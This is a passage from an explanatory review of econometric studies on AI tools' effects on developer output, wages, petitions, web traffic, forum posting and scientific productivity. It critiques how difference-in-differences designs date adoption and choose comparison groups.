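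The two newer estimators reduce it further, whereas in the invented example, removing already-treated controls raised the estimate because the effect was growing. He and colleagues argue that the newer estimators understate an effect that grows with use, because they attribute the company's surge in early 2026 to the time period instead of to AI. This argument isn't convincing on its own, because these estimators were designed for effects that grow. They subtract the rise among developers who had not yet started using AI. If those developers were also submitting many more pull requests, something other than their own use of Cursor or Claude Code must have been responsible.

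Of the 113 developers with no recorded AI use, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written, perhaps using a tool that kept no logs. Including AI users in the comparison group makes the estimated effect too small. When He and colleagues counted these 36 developers as adopters and corrected 87 other start dates, the baseline estimate rose from 42% to 51%.

The study's definition of an AI user could also make its estimates too large. In the baseline, a developer counts as an AI user only in months with logged use. Someone who takes three weeks' holiday writes little code that month and may not open the tool at all, so the month counts as one without AI. The newer estimators normally treat adoption as permanent, which avoids this error and may be another reason they give smaller figures.

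Extra code also makes work for colleagues. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. If developers without AI spent more of their day on reviews, they had less time to write their own code. The gap between users and non-users would then widen even if AI helped users no more than before. The company coped partly by having people review a smaller share of pull requests, which fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

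He and colleagues' preferred estimate is a 46% increase at the level of AI use in April 2026. It combines a jump of about 12% when a developer starts using AI with a further gain as she accumulates AI-written code. The further gain is much less certain, because a developer who is productive for any other reason will also accumulate more AI-written code. They acknowledge this and treat the further gain as an association.

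They also report that developers' output doubled after nine months of use. But that result comes from an event study without a constant for each calendar month. Only developers who started by July 2025 could reach nine months of use before the data ended. For those who started that July, the ninth month was April 2026, when output had doubled across the company.

The event study shows flat output in the months before adoption. This makes it less likely that adopters were already speeding up, but not that they changed their habits in the month they adopted. An ambitious developer might start using AI and also start splitting her work into smaller pull requests, because the company was counting them. He et al. respond that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. That is good evidence against splitting across the company as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adoption. When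 the regression includes a constant for each month, adoption raises the number of pull requests by about 15% and the total lines of code changed by about 6%, but only the first increase is statistically significant. The average pull request did not shrink in this test either, so the data don't show splitting, but they also don't establish that adopters produced more code.

He and colleagues did not calculate Rambachan and Roth's bounds, though the 12% jump would be a good result to test with them. If adopters' output normally moved by 4% from one month to the next relative to their colleagues', a change three times that size, unrelated to AI, would be enough to account for the jump in its first month. The direction of the effect is plausible, and most of the evidence supports it. Its size could be anything from a few per cent to around 50%, and He and colleagues consider the company unusually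 favourable to AI.

### Danish earnings after ChatGPT

Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether higher output had led to higher pay in Denmark, where the national statistics office can link survey answers to official records of monthly earnings and hours. In late 2024 they surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, including software developers, teachers, journalists and office clerks. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded, and the records cover them until December 2024.

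The survey didn't ask when each person had started using chatbots, so Humlum and Vestergaard dated everyone's exposure from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They compared people who had used a chatbot at work by late 2024 with people who had not and whose employers did not encourage it. Using a single date means that nobody already exposed serves as a control. But someone who first tried a chatbot in October 2024 counts as exposed for two years, which dilutes any effect. They therefore looked separately at people who were already using ChatGPT in late 2023, at daily users, and at those who said they saved more than an hour a day. They found no detectable change in any of these groups' earnings relative to non-users'.

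Chatbot users already earned more than non-users before ChatGPT launched, as the earlier Danish survey had found. The gap was about 9% for users whose employers encouraged chatbots and 4% for other users, after adjusting for occupation, age, sex and experience. After the launch, the estimated changes in earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero.

Humlum and Vestergaard's month-by-month estimates rule out changes in earnings above 3%. A second regression, which combines the months of each year, rules out average effects above 2%, the figure in their summary. It also subtracts a straight-line trend, because users' earnings had been growing slightly faster than other people's before chatbots arrived. This is similar to the version of Rambachan and Roth's method that assumes this difference in growth stays constant.

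The regression fits its trend line to the whole period, including the two years after the launch, so the line can absorb part of an effect that builds up slowly. Humlum and Vestergaard note that this happened with the hours people worked in the occupation they held in December 2024. In the monthly estimates, users' hours in that occupation rose more than non-users' after the launch, by about 4% of a full-time job, but the combined regression puts the difference at 1.3%. The regression would understate a slow effect on earnings in the same way, so 3% is the more cautious limit. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, put the limit at 1%, but the March 2026 version replaces it.

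Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people enter jobs for which they lack some of the expertise. They acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, since someone who has just become an IT support worker has more questions to ask a chatbot. They also point out that users and non-users did not differ in mobility before ChatGPT, which argues against users simply being people who change jobs often. This doesn't settle the direction of causation, because the survey recorded chatbot use only after the job changes.

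Large gains in output, like those of the support agents, can occur with almost no effect on pay. Employers may keep the benefit, or workers may spend the time they save on other tasks, as 85% of Danish users said they did. Among users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Humlum and Vestergaard also examined whether chatbots were reducing employment among young people. The share of workers aged 22 to 25 in the affected occupations had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points since October 2022. The fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than about 0.33 points. Since about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, adoption at those workplaces could account for at most 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points of the decline. But a firm can stop hiring juniors because its managers expect AI to do the work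 soon, whether or not its current staff use chatbots. That would reduce hiring in both groups without creating a difference between them.

The same gap exists for earnings, because comparing users with non-users would miss any effect on pay that both groups shared. Humlum and Vestergaard give reasons to doubt that there was such an effect. The 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20% of all Danish earnings, and 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their own pay. A direct test would need workers in the same occupations in a place that chatbots had not yet reached.

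## Countries that got AI tools late or not at all

Companies often launch an AI product in one country months before another, and OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in China or Russia. People in countries without access can serve as a comparison group, and unlike most non-users, they did not choose to be non-users. The main such studies cover petitions, web traffic and online forums, not wages.

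### Longer petitions, no more support

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access on October 2, and Australians got it in mid-December. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used those eleven weeks as a natural experiment, with Australia as the comparison. They analysed 279,131 petitions, of which 237,020 came from the 65 weeks before Change.org began testing the tool and 42,111 from the eleven weeks. They left out the 26 weeks in between, when the company tested different versions on an unknown share of users.

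| | Usual level | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words | 47 to 60 |
| School grade needed to read the median petition | 8 | +1.5 grades | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Variety of vocabulary (different words as a share of all words in a passage) | 0.80 | +0.049 | 0.047 to 0.050 |
| Average similarity between two petitions (scale from −1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 |
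| Share that get a comment within 30 days | about 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to +1.3 |

These figures measure the effect of giving people access to the tool, whether or not they used it. Using a classifier built to recognise the tool's writing, Corpus and colleagues estimate that it drafted over half of the petitions written by people who had access. Australians could still paste in a draft from ChatGPT, so the figures measure the effect of adding a button to the site when people can already use a chatbot elsewhere.

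The seemingly small change in similarity is an average over every pair of petitions posted in the same country and week. If the tool drafts half of all petitions, only a quarter of pairs consist of two AI drafts. If only those pairs became more alike, their similarity rose by 0.056 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 0.22, nearly doubling it.

The change in language is convincing even with a single comparison country, because it is hard to think of a local event that would make petitions 50% longer. But a local event could easily shift the share of petitions with comments by 2.5 percentage points. For example, Australia held a referendum on creating an Indigenous advisory body on October 14, 2023. If the campaign made Australians more likely to comment on petitions, the other countries would look worse by comparison. Corpus and colleagues got similar results when they also used New Zealand and India for comparison.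 That makes a purely Australian cause less likely, although New Zealand held a general election on the same day as the referendum.

The interval for comments includes zero, so the data don't show that the tool did harm, but they do rule out more than a small average benefit. If half of the petitions used the tool and the rest were unaffected, an AI draft raised the chance of a comment by at most 2.7 points. The week-by-week results show a larger drop, about 5 points in most weeks, but their baseline is only the last week before testing. The 2.5-point estimate uses the average of all 65 earlier weeks, which is a steadier baseline.

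Poor writing does not explain the lack of improvement, since independent raters scored petitions from the period with the tool almost a standard deviation higher for writing quality and nearly as much higher for persuasiveness. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have been polished but short on substance, that readers may have suspected AI, or that people may have done less to promote petitions they had hardly written. Petition titles became less specific, which fits the first explanation.

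Another possibility is that petitions compete for the same readers. If a well-written petition gets a comment that another would have received, the tool helps its user without changing the national average. A comparison between countries cannot detect that gain. Change.org's own test could have detected it, because some users had the tool while others in the same country did not, but outsiders don't know who was in which group.

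Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people in the three early countries who wrote more than one petition. Those who gained the tool between their first and second petitions wrote 39% more the second time, compared with 6% to 7% for people who had it both times or neither time. This supports the finding about length. The results for comments are less clear:

| Access to the tool | Change in the odds of a comment, second petition against first |
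|---|---|
| Neither petition | −18%, not significant |
| Second petition only | −25% |
| Both petitions | −34% |

Second petitions tend to do worse than first ones, perhaps because people who have had a success are more likely to try again. Corpus and colleagues take the 25% fall as a sign that access goes with worse outcomes, but the fall was largest among people whose access had not changed, and the gap between −18% and −25% is well within the margin of error.

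### English as a stand-in for America

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. Google began testing them on some American searches on March 22, 2024, and gave them to all American users in mid-May. Britain, India, Japan, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil followed on August 15, and more than 100 countries had them by the end of October. The first EU countries got them in March 2025.

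Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated how many Wikipedia visits these summaries replace. The public data do not show where readers are, so they used English to represent America and another language to represent places without the summaries. Many articles exist in several languages, and interest in a topic tends to rise and fall in all of them together. Subtracting the change in visits to the German article from the change in visits to its English counterpart removes this shared movement.

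The first version of their paper compared 52,262 English articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. It reported that the summaries had cut English traffic by about 15%. That figure depends heavily on whether the parallel trends assumption is that, without the summaries, views in each language would have changed by the same number or by the same percentage. The averages below are daily views per article.

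| | October 28 to March 21 | March 22 to August 14 | Change in views | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
| Four other languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −13.5% |

If each English article would have lost 21 views anyway, like the others, the summaries reduced its views by 221, or 15%. But English articles have almost ten times as many readers, so they should lose more views than the others in a quiet season. If they would have lost 13.5% anyway, the summaries reduced traffic by only about 3.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan got the same 3.5% from a regression in percentages. They reported it as a robustness check and kept 15% as their main result, partly because publishers' income depends on the number of views. That is a good reason to express the loss in views, but it doesn't justify assuming that a large site and a small one would have lost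 the same number anyway.

A revised version uses percentages throughout. It counts only visits from search engines, which the summaries should affect more directly, and covers about 500,000 articles in each comparison. Between May and December 2024, search visits to English articles fell by 5.5% relative to their German versions (interval 3% to 8%) and by 4.8% relative to their French versions (2% to 7%).

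A comparison with Japanese articles gives a fall of 16.5%. If language were a good substitute for exposure to the summaries, the choice of comparison language should matter much less. Part of the discrepancy is probably seasonal. The Japanese comparison has to stop in July 2024, before Japan got the summaries, so it compares May to July with the previous December to April. American students are on holiday for much of May to July, while Japanese schools stay open until late July. Germany and France have summer holidays too, and their comparisons continue through the autumn.

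Reading the English Wikipedia is also an imprecise sign that someone is in America. Readers in India or Germany count as exposed even in months when Google was not showing summaries there. If Americans make up 40% of the English edition's search visits and only they saw summaries, a 5.5% fall overall means a fall of about 14% among Americans. The true figure is probably lower, because British and Indian readers also had the summaries from August. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan excluded the Spanish edition because its readers are spread across the United States, Mexico and Spain, which got the summaries at different times. A cleaner comparison would be between American and British readers of the same English article between May and August 2024.

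News events also affect Wikipedia traffic differently in each language. Germany hosted the European football championship in June and July 2024, and Paris hosted the Olympics soon afterwards. Both events could have sent German and French readers to Wikipedia and made English traffic look weaker by comparison. The American election in November would have made English traffic look stronger.

English traffic was already fluctuating relative to German and French traffic before May 2024, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan applied Rambachan and Roth's method, which limits later monthly drift to a multiple of the largest earlier monthly change. The results remain significant up to a multiple of 0.40 for German and 0.35 for French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan call this considerable robustness because drift can accumulate over eight months. At a multiple of 0.40, the average could be off by as much as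 1.8 times the largest earlier monthly change. This defence is fair, but five months of earlier data are too few to estimate the size of a normal monthly change with much confidence.

### One product, two launch dates

AI Overviews also link to discussions on the forum site Reddit, but Google bars the site's adult communities from the summaries. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) compared 70,683 ordinary communities with 34,329 adult ones. Although they compared communities rather than countries, they still had to decide when to count the summaries as having arrived, because Reddit has users all over the world.

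They used August 15, 2024, the date of the first international launch, as the start and found that comments in ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to adult ones. Using the American launch on May 14 instead gives a rise of 10.1%. Either date makes a real effect look smaller, because the August start leaves three months in the "before" period when Americans already had the summaries, while the May start includes three months in the "after" period when British and Indian users did not.

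In the monthly estimates, commenting in ordinary communities relative to adult ones was significantly lower in June than in July, so part of the rise came after the American launch but before the international one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to early exposure in the United States. The presidential election is another possible explanation, because a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the race in July 2024, and people discuss politics mainly in ordinary communities. Zhang and colleagues ran placebo tests for Reddit's licensing deal with Google, a change to Google's ranking system and Reddit's stock market listing, but these can't rule out the election because all three events happened before May.

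Comparing Reddit communities for individual cities makes use of both dates. If the summaries caused the rise, comments in communities for American cities should have increased relative to those for British cities in May, and the gap should have started to narrow in August.

Comments in the adult communities also fell, from 32 to 29 a day. That fall accounts for more than a quarter of the estimated effect, so it matters whether those communities would have declined anyway.

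### Who gets a tool first, and for how long

Companies choose the order of their launches, and may start with their largest market, countries whose language their model handles best, or places where they expect the fewest legal problems. Difference-in-differences doesn't require a random order, but the reason for the order must not affect the outcome except through the launch date.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology companies can favour their own services, began to apply to Google's search engine in March 2024, and Google changed its European results pages to comply. If the Act also delayed the launch of AI Overviews in Europe, it affected both the launch date and the outcome being studied, and it did so during the "before" months of the German and French comparisons. The changes mainly concerned searches for flights, hotels, products and the like, so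 they probably had little effect on Wikipedia, but they would be a serious problem for a study of travel websites with the same design.

Launch order also limits how well results from one country apply to others. If a company launches first where its tool works best, early estimates will be too optimistic for the countries that follow. Later countries may also get a better product. Change.org, for example, had spent half a year testing and adjusting its tool by the time Australians could use it.

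The comparison ends when the late group gets the tool, and the newer estimators for staggered adoption can't extend it. Eleven weeks is long enough to detect that petitions read differently, but too short to tell whether readers will learn over a year to ignore the new style. Even a petition posted within those weeks, in early December, could collect its comments after Australia had the tool.

The late launch allows a second test. If the tool made American petitions longer, Australian ones should have lengthened by a similar amount after mid-December. Corpus and colleagues report that the countries moved in parallel again once all of them had the tool, but a matching jump in Australia would be stronger evidence that the tool made petitions longer.

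### Forums in countries without ChatGPT

If a company never launches its product in a country, researchers can in principle keep comparing that country with others indefinitely. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public, with its Russian-language version and with Segmentfault, a similar Chinese site, because ChatGPT had not launched in Russia or China. It also uses two mathematics forums for comparison, because the free version of ChatGPT was poor at advanced mathematics at the time.

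The main data run from January 2022 to May 2023, with 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 after. Relative to the four other forums, the number of questions and answers on Stack Overflow was about 15% lower on average after the release, and 25% lower by the end of the 25 weeks. The first version of the paper, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), reported a 16% decrease in weekly posts.

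Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25% a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the other forums too. Stack Overflow went from about 60,000 posts a week to 40,000, a fall of a third. If that is a 25% fall relative to the other forums, posting on those forums must have fallen by roughly a tenth. ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow would then range from 25%, if it caused none of that tenth, to a third, if it caused all of it.

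This reasoning assumes that nothing else made posting on the forums diverge, but both comparison countries went through upheaval in these months. Many Russian programmers emigrated after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the mobilisation that September. China dropped most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, and a huge wave of infections followed. Nobody knows how these events affected posting. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had also been falling for years, by about 7,000 each year, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked their results with an adjustment for each forum's earlier trend.

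The mathematics forums are worth including because they are less exposed to politics in Russia and China. The best evidence comes from within Stack Overflow, where the number of questions and answers tended to fall most for the most widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training material. A war or an epidemic would not produce that pattern. But with one affected forum and four others, a permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.2, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

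### Signs of ChatGPT where it is blocked

The Russian and Chinese forums are useful for comparison only if programmers there used ChatGPT less. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, give reason to doubt this, at least for scientists. They looked for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts of preprints, papers researchers post online before publication.

The researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished copies by their wording. Early versions of ChatGPT overused some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and avoided others. The classifier averages the probability of AI use predicted by four standard methods and flags an abstract if the result is above one half.

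To measure false positives, Bao and colleagues ran their detector on papers from before ChatGPT's release. In biology and medicine, it flagged 2.4% of papers from countries without legal access and 2.0% from countries with it. On arXiv, a server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, it flagged 2.8% of papers from countries without access and 4.5% from countries with it. So false positives can't explain a higher rate in countries without access.

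By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. At that point, China's first major legal chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, was not yet open to the general public. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, papers whose authors all lacked legal access were more likely to show signs of ChatGPT use, by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points on arXiv.

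There was no significant gap in the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only well-known chatbot. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that the restrictions did not work even then, but the classifier flagged hardly more biology papers in those weeks than it had before ChatGPT existed. If almost nobody was using ChatGPT anywhere, similar rates are weak evidence about whether the restrictions worked.

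The block may still have reduced use in China, even though use there was higher. Researchers who write in a second language have more to gain from ChatGPT, so without the block the Chinese figure might have been 40%. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher in those without legal access. That makes it less likely that the block had a large effect, but China may differ from South Korea or Japan in other ways, such as the pressure on scientists to publish in English.

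The classifier also detects only ChatGPT use in abstracts. It would count an American who has ChatGPT write code for an experiment but writes her own abstract as a non-user. If polishing text is more common in China and coding help is more common elsewhere, the gap in total use could be smaller than the gap in abstracts, or even reversed.

### When the comparison group has the tool too

OpenAI required an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. People in blocked countries could buy both, buy a ready-made account, or connect through someone else's server. Some Italians got around their country's ban in similar ways, but that ban lasted only four weeks, while sellers in China and Russia have had years to build a market in workarounds.

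ChatGPT use in blocked countries can reverse the sign of an estimated effect as well as shrink it. Suppose ChatGPT raises the output of each scientist who uses it by 10%, and that 11% of scientists use it in open countries and 22% in blocked ones. Average output rises by 1.1% in the open countries and by 2.2% in the blocked ones. A researcher who treats the blocked countries as free of AI will subtract their increase from that of the open countries, get −1.1 percentage points, and conclude that access to ChatGPT makes scientists less productive.

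A researcher who has measured use in both groups of countries can still recover the right answer. Use is 11 percentage points lower in the open countries, so she divides the −1.1% difference by −0.11 and gets 10%. This works only if users gain equally in both places, and it becomes unreliable when use is nearly the same in both.

The results for scientists may not apply to programmers. If ChatGPT use had been twice as common among programmers in Russia and China as elsewhere, and it had replaced forum posts just as readily, their forums should have lost more posts than Stack Overflow, but they lost fewer. Either programmers there used ChatGPT less, or it was a poorer substitute for forum posts in Russian and Chinese. The claim of a lower bound holds in both cases, provided that other events did not cause the difference.

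Leakage also changes over time. Software developers in China had long used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, which companies use to build the models into their own products. GZERO Media reports that OpenAI then closed this route. The closure took effect in July 2024, so in any study that spans that date, the comparison group's access changes partway through. Researchers could also study the closure itself as a ban. But Chinese developers could use Chinese models by then, so researchers would be measuring the effect of losing OpenAI's models rather than AI altogether.

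## Scientists whose AI use was dated from their own papers

Bao and colleagues used traces of ChatGPT in abstracts to compare countries. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used similar traces to work out when individual scientists started using AI, then compared how many papers each one posted before and after. They reported in *Science* that output rose by 36% to 60%. Critics have since shown that this way of dating adoption produces a rise even if AI has no effect.

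### The first flagged abstract

The data cover 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences and law). The researchers left out arXiv's main AI fields, which were growing quickly anyway. They followed 168,553 authors who had posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021, and counted their monthly preprints from January 2022.

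Like Bao and colleagues, Kusumegi and colleagues built their detector by comparing the wording of older abstracts with AI-rewritten copies. The detector estimates what share of an abstract AI wrote or altered and flags any abstract above 10%.

Authors count as adopters from the month of their first flagged abstract. Authors with no flagged abstracts form the comparison group, and each was given a random start date. A stacked difference-in-differences regression gave increases in paper output of 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. These figures appear to be coefficients on a natural-log scale, where 0.362 corresponds to a rise of about 44%. A simpler regression estimated the gain on arXiv at 0.83 papers a year, for authors who had averaged 2.38 in 2022.

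The gains were largest for people with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 89.3% on bioRxiv, compared with 40.0% for people with names classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries. Kusumegi and colleagues took this as a sign that AI helps most where writing in English is hardest. They wrote that they had not established causation and that the adoption dates might depend on output.

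### Why the month before adoption looks quiet

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, worked out how that dependence affects the estimate. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance that it flags at least one of n papers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3, that is 30% for an author who posts one paper in a month and 76% for one who posts four. The rule therefore tends to date adoption to months when an author posts many papers. No paper can have been flagged in the month before, so that month tends to have unusually few.

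Suppose authors post an average of one preprint a month, following a Poisson distribution (the usual model for events that occur independently at a steady rate). Suppose also that AI has no effect on this rate and that the detector flags 30% of papers at random. An author then averages 0.3 flagged papers and 0.7 unflagged ones a month. Before her first flagged paper, all her papers are unflagged by definition, so she averages 0.7 a month. Afterwards both kinds count, and she averages 1.

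| Expected preprints per month | Month before | First flagged month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author who gets a flag | 0.70 | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| Author who never gets one | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The study would report a rise of 1 ÷ 0.7 − 1, or about 43% (0.357 in logs), although nobody's habits changed. The comparison group can't correct this, because its members have no flagged papers in any month after ChatGPT's release, so their expected output stays at 0.7. An event study would also seem to support the result in this example, since both groups have the same expected output in every month before adoption.

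The published graph leaves out the first flagged month, where the problem would be obvious. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded that month from their overall estimate because adopters, by definition, post a paper in it. When Renault and colleagues ran the original code with the month restored, output rose sharply in that month. A large jump is unavoidable because every adopter posted at least one preprint in the month of adoption, while the average arXiv author in the study posted one only about every five months.

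A better detector would not solve the problem. Suppose scientists use AI for a random 30% of their papers, it saves them no time, and the detector identifies all of those papers correctly. The month before the first AI-assisted paper still has no AI-assisted papers, so the false rise is again 43%.

Newer estimators for staggered adoption don't help either, because they assume the adoption dates are correct, and here the error comes from those dates. Renault and colleagues tried other modern estimators and got similar results.

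### Random flags and ordinary words

Renault and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation of 100,000 authors in which AI had no effect and each author's output varied randomly around a constant average. Across 1,000 runs, dating each author's adoption of AI from their first flagged paper gave a statistically significant positive effect in 99.8% of tests. With random adoption dates, the figure was 4.9%, about what a test at the 5% significance level should give when there is no effect.

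They then rebuilt the arXiv study from public records and replaced the detector with rules that carry no information about AI use. In one test they kept the detector but shifted the study period to January 2020 through June 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

| What sets the adoption date | Average estimate after adoption (logs) | Equivalent rise |
|---|---|---|
| First abstract flagged by the AI detector | 0.36 | 43% |
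| First abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 | 45% |
| First abstract flagged at random | 0.30 | 35% |
| First abstract flagged by the AI detector, before ChatGPT | 0.11 | 12% |

The last row is the clearest evidence of the artifact in real data, because ChatGPT can't have affected it. Its estimate is much smaller than the first row's, but that doesn't show that the difference is a real effect. The detector flags fewer papers from before ChatGPT, and a lower flag rate produces a smaller artifact. When papers were flagged at random, the estimate was 0.16 with 10% of papers flagged, 0.31 with 20% and 0.44 with 30%.

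The flag rate may also explain two of the original study's other findings. When Kusumegi and colleagues raised the detector's threshold from 10% to 50%, the arXiv estimate fell from 0.362 to 0.201. They argued that a stricter threshold misses lighter AI use and so puts some users in the comparison group. Renault and colleagues point out that a stricter threshold also flags fewer papers, which shrinks the artifact.

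The larger gains among Asian scientists could arise in the same way. Bao and colleagues found flag rates of 22% in China and 11% in countries with legal access to ChatGPT. In the Poisson example, these rates would produce false rises of 28% and 12%, so AI would appear to help Chinese authors more even if it helped nobody.

Renault and colleagues do not claim that AI leaves scientists' output unchanged, and they did not try to calculate how much of the 36% is real. The journal *PNAS* has since published their comment. In the abstract posted by RITM, Renault's research centre, which is more strongly worded than the May version, they conclude that the dating rule alone creates spurious evidence of productivity gains.

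### What survives in the original authors' reply

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the artifact is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. Because its size depends on the share of papers flagged, they reran the study with random flags on 14.7% of papers, the same share their detector flags, and subtracted the result. The detector's estimate was higher than the random-flag estimate by 0.119 (95% interval 0.068 to 0.169), or about 13%. At the stricter threshold, which flags 5.4% of papers, the difference was 0.183, or about 20%.

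According to the reply, the artifact is small relative to the measured association. That is consistent with the result at the strict threshold, where most of the original 0.201 remains. But at the threshold used for the headline figures, the excess of 0.119 is about a third of the original 0.362, so the artifact would account for the other two thirds.

Kusumegi and colleagues say this subtraction removes too much. If AI makes scientists more productive, they post more papers after adopting it, so random flags are more likely to land in those months and the random rule would pick up part of the real gain. In support, they show that scientists their detector classed as adopters were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among the randomly flagged authors as chance would predict.

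But the subtraction could also remove too little, because random flags are spread evenly over everyone's papers, while real ones probably cluster among people who use AI regularly. Suppose the detector flags half of the papers by 30% of authors and none by anyone else. That is 15% of all papers, which would create a false rise of about 18% if the flags were random. But for these regular users, a month without a flag has only half their normal output, so the false rise is 100%.

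A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing periods that the detector's flags don't restrict. Kusumegi and colleagues took authors with a flagged paper in 2023 and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output was 17.3% higher in 2024, or 25.1% higher at the strict threshold, and the same comparison on data from before ChatGPT showed almost no change. The analysis has no comparison group, so it counts any general increase in posting between 2022 and 2024 as an effect of AI.

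Another analysis brings back the comparison group by matching authors who get their first flag in a given month with authors who posted equally many papers that month but have had no flag yet. Neither group had a flag in the month before, and both can have flags afterwards, so the artifact should largely cancel. The estimate is 0.068, or about 7% (interval 5% to 9%). Kusumegi and colleagues call this a lower bound, because some of the comparison authors start using AI later. Clustered flags could still push the estimate up, since regular AI users post fewer papers in the month before adoption than the authors they are matched with.

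They also compared authors whose papers looked most AI-written with authors whose papers looked least AI-written, flagging the same small share of papers each time. The estimates differed by 15.3% when each rule flagged 0.2% of papers. The artifact is tiny at such a low rate, so this is good evidence that AI use is correlated with higher output.

The reply makes it likely that scientists who started using AI posted more papers, perhaps 7% to 25% more. AI may not have caused the increase, and Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that it did. A scientist with three nearly finished projects has more reason to ask ChatGPT for help with writing, and would have posted more papers that year anyway.

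### One start date for everyone

*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025, updated October 2026) avoids the first-flag rule by using ChatGPT's release as the start date for everyone. It covers 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and the other social sciences, and counts peer-reviewed articles instead of preprints. Researchers who wrote with AI published 19% more than similar authors in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025.

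Filimonovic and colleagues still used authors' later papers to decide who wrote with AI. They chose 12 words and word stems whose use had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025, and classed an author as an AI-assisted writer if these words made up a larger share of her titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release than before. If she had never used the words before the release, a single use afterwards was enough, and each extra paper gave her another chance to use one.

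An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose authors publish an average of two papers in the three years after the release, none of them used the words before, and a fifth of all papers now contain at least one of the words by chance. An author with one paper then has a 20% chance of being classed as an AI writer, and an author with five has a 67% chance. Among authors with at least one paper, which the study requires, those classed as AI writers would average 2.8 papers and the others 2.0, a 40% gap even though AI had no effect.

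Matching authors on their earlier output, as Filimonovic and colleagues did, can't remove this gap, because the gap comes from later papers. The words also became more common each year, so papers from 2025 were the most likely to get an author classed as an AI writer. That could explain part of the growth from 19% to 72%. Repeating the procedure with a false release date several years before ChatGPT, and with words that became more common then, would show how large the error is.

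### Adoption dates from outside the papers

The safest way to date a scientist's AI use is by a start date the scientist didn't choose. If a university buys ChatGPT accounts for all its staff from September, busy and quiet scientists get access on the same date. Researchers could estimate the effect of access by comparing the university's research output with that of universities that buy licences later. They would still need to check that universities don't buy licences just as their research is expanding. Staff who already used the free version would make the measured effect smaller.

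Elsewhere in their original study, Kusumegi and colleagues used a product launch for the same purpose. Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, a date that users' own reading could not have determined. The researchers compared people who reached arXiv papers through Bing with people who came through Google, using 246 million visits. After the launch, Bing users opened books at a 26.3% higher rate relative to Google users, and the papers they opened were slightly newer. This part of the study measured only reading, not how many papers anyone wrote.

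Usage logs, which He and colleagues used to date adoption among software developers, can have the same dating problem. If a scientist opens a chatbot only when she has a paper to write, her first login will tend to fall in a busy month, just as her first flagged abstract does. Logs are safer when they record the date an employer activated the account. Researchers can also ask people when they started, but people may misremember.

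With random assignment, a lottery would decide who gets the tool and when, so the date would be certain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) takes this approach in a global field experiment.

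## Chinese school students who took up AI at different times

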